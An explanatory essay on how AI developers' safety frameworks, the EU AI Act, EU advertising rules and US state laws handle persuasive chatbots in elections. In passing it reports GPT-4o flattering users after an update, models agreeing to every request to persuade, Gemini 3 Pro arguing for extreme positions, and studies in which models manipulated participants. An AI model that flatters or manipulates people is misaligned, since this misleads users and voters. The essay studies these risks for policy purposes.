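A label naming who paid for a campaign's chatbot would be more useful than one that only identifies it as AI. If voters know that a landlords' association paid for the chatbot, they can tell which way it is likely to lean. A Lincoln chatbot needs the same label, because "AI-generated" doesn't show who chose Lincoln or which of his speeches the model received. Gallegos and colleagues did not test a label that names a sponsor, so it is unclear how much it would reduce persuasion.

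### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. The first version tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. Its highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest.

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria, and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions.

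That conclusion depends heavily on how OpenAI defines harm. Researchers can measure persuasion, and a country can rarely rerun an election. But a changed election result does not in itself kill anyone or destroy property, so it would not count as severe under that definition, no matter how many votes a model changed.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the need for a wider response does not relieve OpenAI of responsibility. He also quoted an evaluation generated with OpenAI's model o3, which described the company's argument as coherent but unconvincing and recommended restoring persuasion as at least a research category, the framework's status for risks that need more study. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage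 rules.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three replacements for tracking persuasion as a risk category: the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave; restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying a model that reaches the High level in a tracked category, but a high score for persuasion no longer triggers that requirement.

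The replacements also leave gaps. The *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI's products do not yet fully follow it, as an update that made GPT-4o flatter users had shown. In an August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreed to every request to persuade people about immigration or the minimum wage.

A model that argues about the minimum wage does not necessarily break its developer's rules, because such arguments are ordinary political speech. Whether a request violates a ban on campaigning depends on who is asking and why, and a model can rarely tell a campaign from a student preparing for a debate. The developer therefore has to detect campaigns from their accounts and patterns of use.

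OpenAI has since addressed persuasion again, but in a weaker form. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian requirements, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and gives election interference as an example. The framework sets capability tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring can reveal an influence operation that no laboratory test would predict, but it may do so only after the operation has reached voters.

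OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework again. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI announced the rewrite in August 2026 because of its newest model's hacking abilities, not because of persuasion. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers for which it sets a "critical capability level", the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. The April version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps this threshold, which covers models whose manipulative abilities someone could misuse to cause large-scale harm. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing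 the model to the public.

In March 2026 the company described how it tests for this in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), which reports nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the studies in detail. The researchers randomly assigned people to a model explicitly instructed to manipulate them, a model that steered them without such instructions, or a comparison condition without AI. They measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and whether it changed what people believed or did, for example in a simulated investment.

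The models used manipulative tactics most often when told to. They were least effective on health, where the researchers tracked which dietary supplements people preferred. Success in one field did not predict success in another, so developers can't use tests on supplements or investments to predict how well a model would manipulate voters.

King calls the threshold exploratory. It also measures what a model can do rather than what it will agree to do. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would argue for harmful positions, including on radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models almost always refused, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. A company can therefore have a formal threshold for manipulation and still release a model that rarely refuses to persuade, though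 Gemini's compliance does not mean it had crossed Google's threshold.

Another weakness of the framework is that it lets Google DeepMind consider what other public models can already do when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing one more adds little risk. That reasoning makes sense for a single company, but as persuasive models without safeguards spread, every developer can more easily justify releasing another.

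### Anthropic and the midterms

Anthropic once banned nearly all campaign and lobbying content. In September 2025 it narrowed the ban to uses that deceive voters, disrupt elections or target voters for a campaign. A candidate's staff could ask Claude to draft a speech, but not to use a voter database to choose a different message for each person. The rule restricts profiling but allows arguments full of facts, although profiling added less than a point of persuasion in the 2025 experiments and such arguments added more.

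Before the 2026 midterms, Anthropic also tested its models for political even-handedness. The test gives a model matching requests from opposite sides, such as arguments for and against a policy, and compares the answers for quality and willingness to help. In November 2025 the company reported that its leading models were even-handed in about 95% of cases. A Claude model did the grading, so independent graders would need to confirm the result. The test addresses the unequal treatment that Potter and colleagues found when models answered questions about Biden and Trump. It does not limit how persuasive a model can be when an operator asks it to take one side.

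Anthropic's third measure is detecting misuse, which is how it found the Malaysian operation and the network of fake news sites. Detection works only when the operators use Anthropic's own service, where it can see what they ask for.

### The EU's AI Act

Laws can reach campaigns that developers' policies miss. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. The ban applies if a system

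- uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques,
- materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision,
- leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and
- causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

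Suppose a campaign's chatbot falsely tells tenants that a rent cap will halve their rent. It probably meets the first three conditions. The fourth is less certain, because the Act's introductory text mainly concerns harm to health or finances, and it is unclear whether a vote cast on false information counts as harm. A chatbot that gives only true figures supporting one side would probably not be banned, because it would not meet the first condition.

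The Act also classes systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. It exempts tools that voters don't interact with directly, such as software for planning canvassing routes. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test for accuracy, allow human oversight and keep logs of how the system operates. Of these duties, logging matters most for persuasion, because it would give regulators a record of private conversations. The duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

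Whether the Act treats a system as high-risk on this ground depends largely on whether someone intends it to influence votes. A party that downloads an open model and sets it up to win votes becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the Act's exemption for open-source software does not cover that system. A general assistant that unintentionally shifts its users' views is not high-risk on this ground, even though it may reach far more voters. A chatbot that argues for a new law when no vote is planned is not high-risk on this ground either.

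Chatbot providers have a simpler duty under Article 50, which has applied since August 2026. They must make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Evidence from Gallegos and colleagues suggests that this will inform voters but won't make them much harder to persuade.

### Europe's advertising rules

The EU's regulation on political advertising, in force for most purposes since October 2025, comes closer to the label that voters need. A political advertisement must carry a notice that identifies it as political, names its sponsor and the election it concerns, and shows whether the sponsor targeted it at particular people. The regulation also bans online targeting based on profiles that use sensitive data such as religion or political opinions.

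The definition of an advertisement is broad enough to include messages a chatbot sends for a party, whether or not AI wrote them. But many of the duties apply to companies paid to publish advertisements, and a party's duties are less clear when it runs a chatbot on its own website. The targeting rules would restrict a chatbot that selects voters from a file of their beliefs. They are harder to apply when a voter volunteers her opinions during the conversation and the chatbot adapts its arguments to them.

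The regulation has also affected reach indirectly, because Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU rather than comply. A European campaign therefore can't recruit people for its chatbot through Meta advertisements, as Chen and colleagues did in the US. Since recruitment limits these chatbots more than persuasiveness does, losing these advertisements may hinder them more than any rule about what they write.

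### American state laws

California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot online to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote. An operator can comply by disclosing that the bot is a bot, which seems to make it only slightly less persuasive. The law applies to websites and apps, so it may not cover the text messages that American campaigns now favour.

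More than half of US states also regulate political deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated images, recordings or videos. These laws typically require a label or restrict deceptive depictions of candidates near an election, and would seldom apply to a written conversation. They must also comply with the US Constitution's protection of political speech. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes for violating that protection.

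Historical characters mostly fall outside these laws because they are not candidates. California separately protects a dead person's voice and likeness, but only for 70 years after death, and Abraham Lincoln, Henry George and Huey Long all died longer ago than that. A chatbot that writes in Lincoln's style also doesn't copy his voice or face.

Since February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission has treated AI-generated voices as artificial voices under the law on automated calls, so callers, including political campaigns, generally need a person's consent before using one to call a mobile phone.

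| Rule | Open model run by a campaign | Historical persona |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Applies if it deceives people and causes significant harm | Same test, which borrowed authority alone probably fails |
| EU high-risk duties, from December 2027 | Apply if the campaign intends to influence votes | Apply to a party's Lincoln, but not to a museum's |
| EU political advertising rules | Apply, though the duties for a party's own website are unclear | Apply if it speaks for a party or campaign |
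| California's bot law | Applies if an online bot hides that it is a bot to deceive voters | Does not apply if the persona discloses that it is an AI |
| State deepfake laws | Rarely apply to text | Rarely apply, since the person is not a candidate |

None of these laws requires a persona to match the historical record. A campaign could label its Lincoln chatbot as AI, name itself as the sponsor and still program it to argue for a tax Lincoln never considered.

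### Small models outside developers' control

Developers can't enforce their safeguards once someone else has a copy of the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can delete an accuracy instruction from its prompt, and no company sees the conversations. They also don't need a frontier model to persuade people. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters became about as persuasive as GPT-4o when a reward model chose its replies.

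A model of that size is also well below the level at which the EU regulates the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Meta trained the small Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives

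6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²³

That is about one-fourteenth of the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to cover such models would burden many developers whose models have nothing to do with politics, and it would not recall the copies people already have.

Google DeepMind acknowledges a version of this problem in its framework, warning that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. For persuasion, those organisations would include every group able to run a small open model. Laws that bind the operator can still be enforced against a political party or registered campaign, which has a name, a bank account and a reputation to lose. They are much harder to enforce against a covert group abroad, which can secretly run the same model on its own computers.
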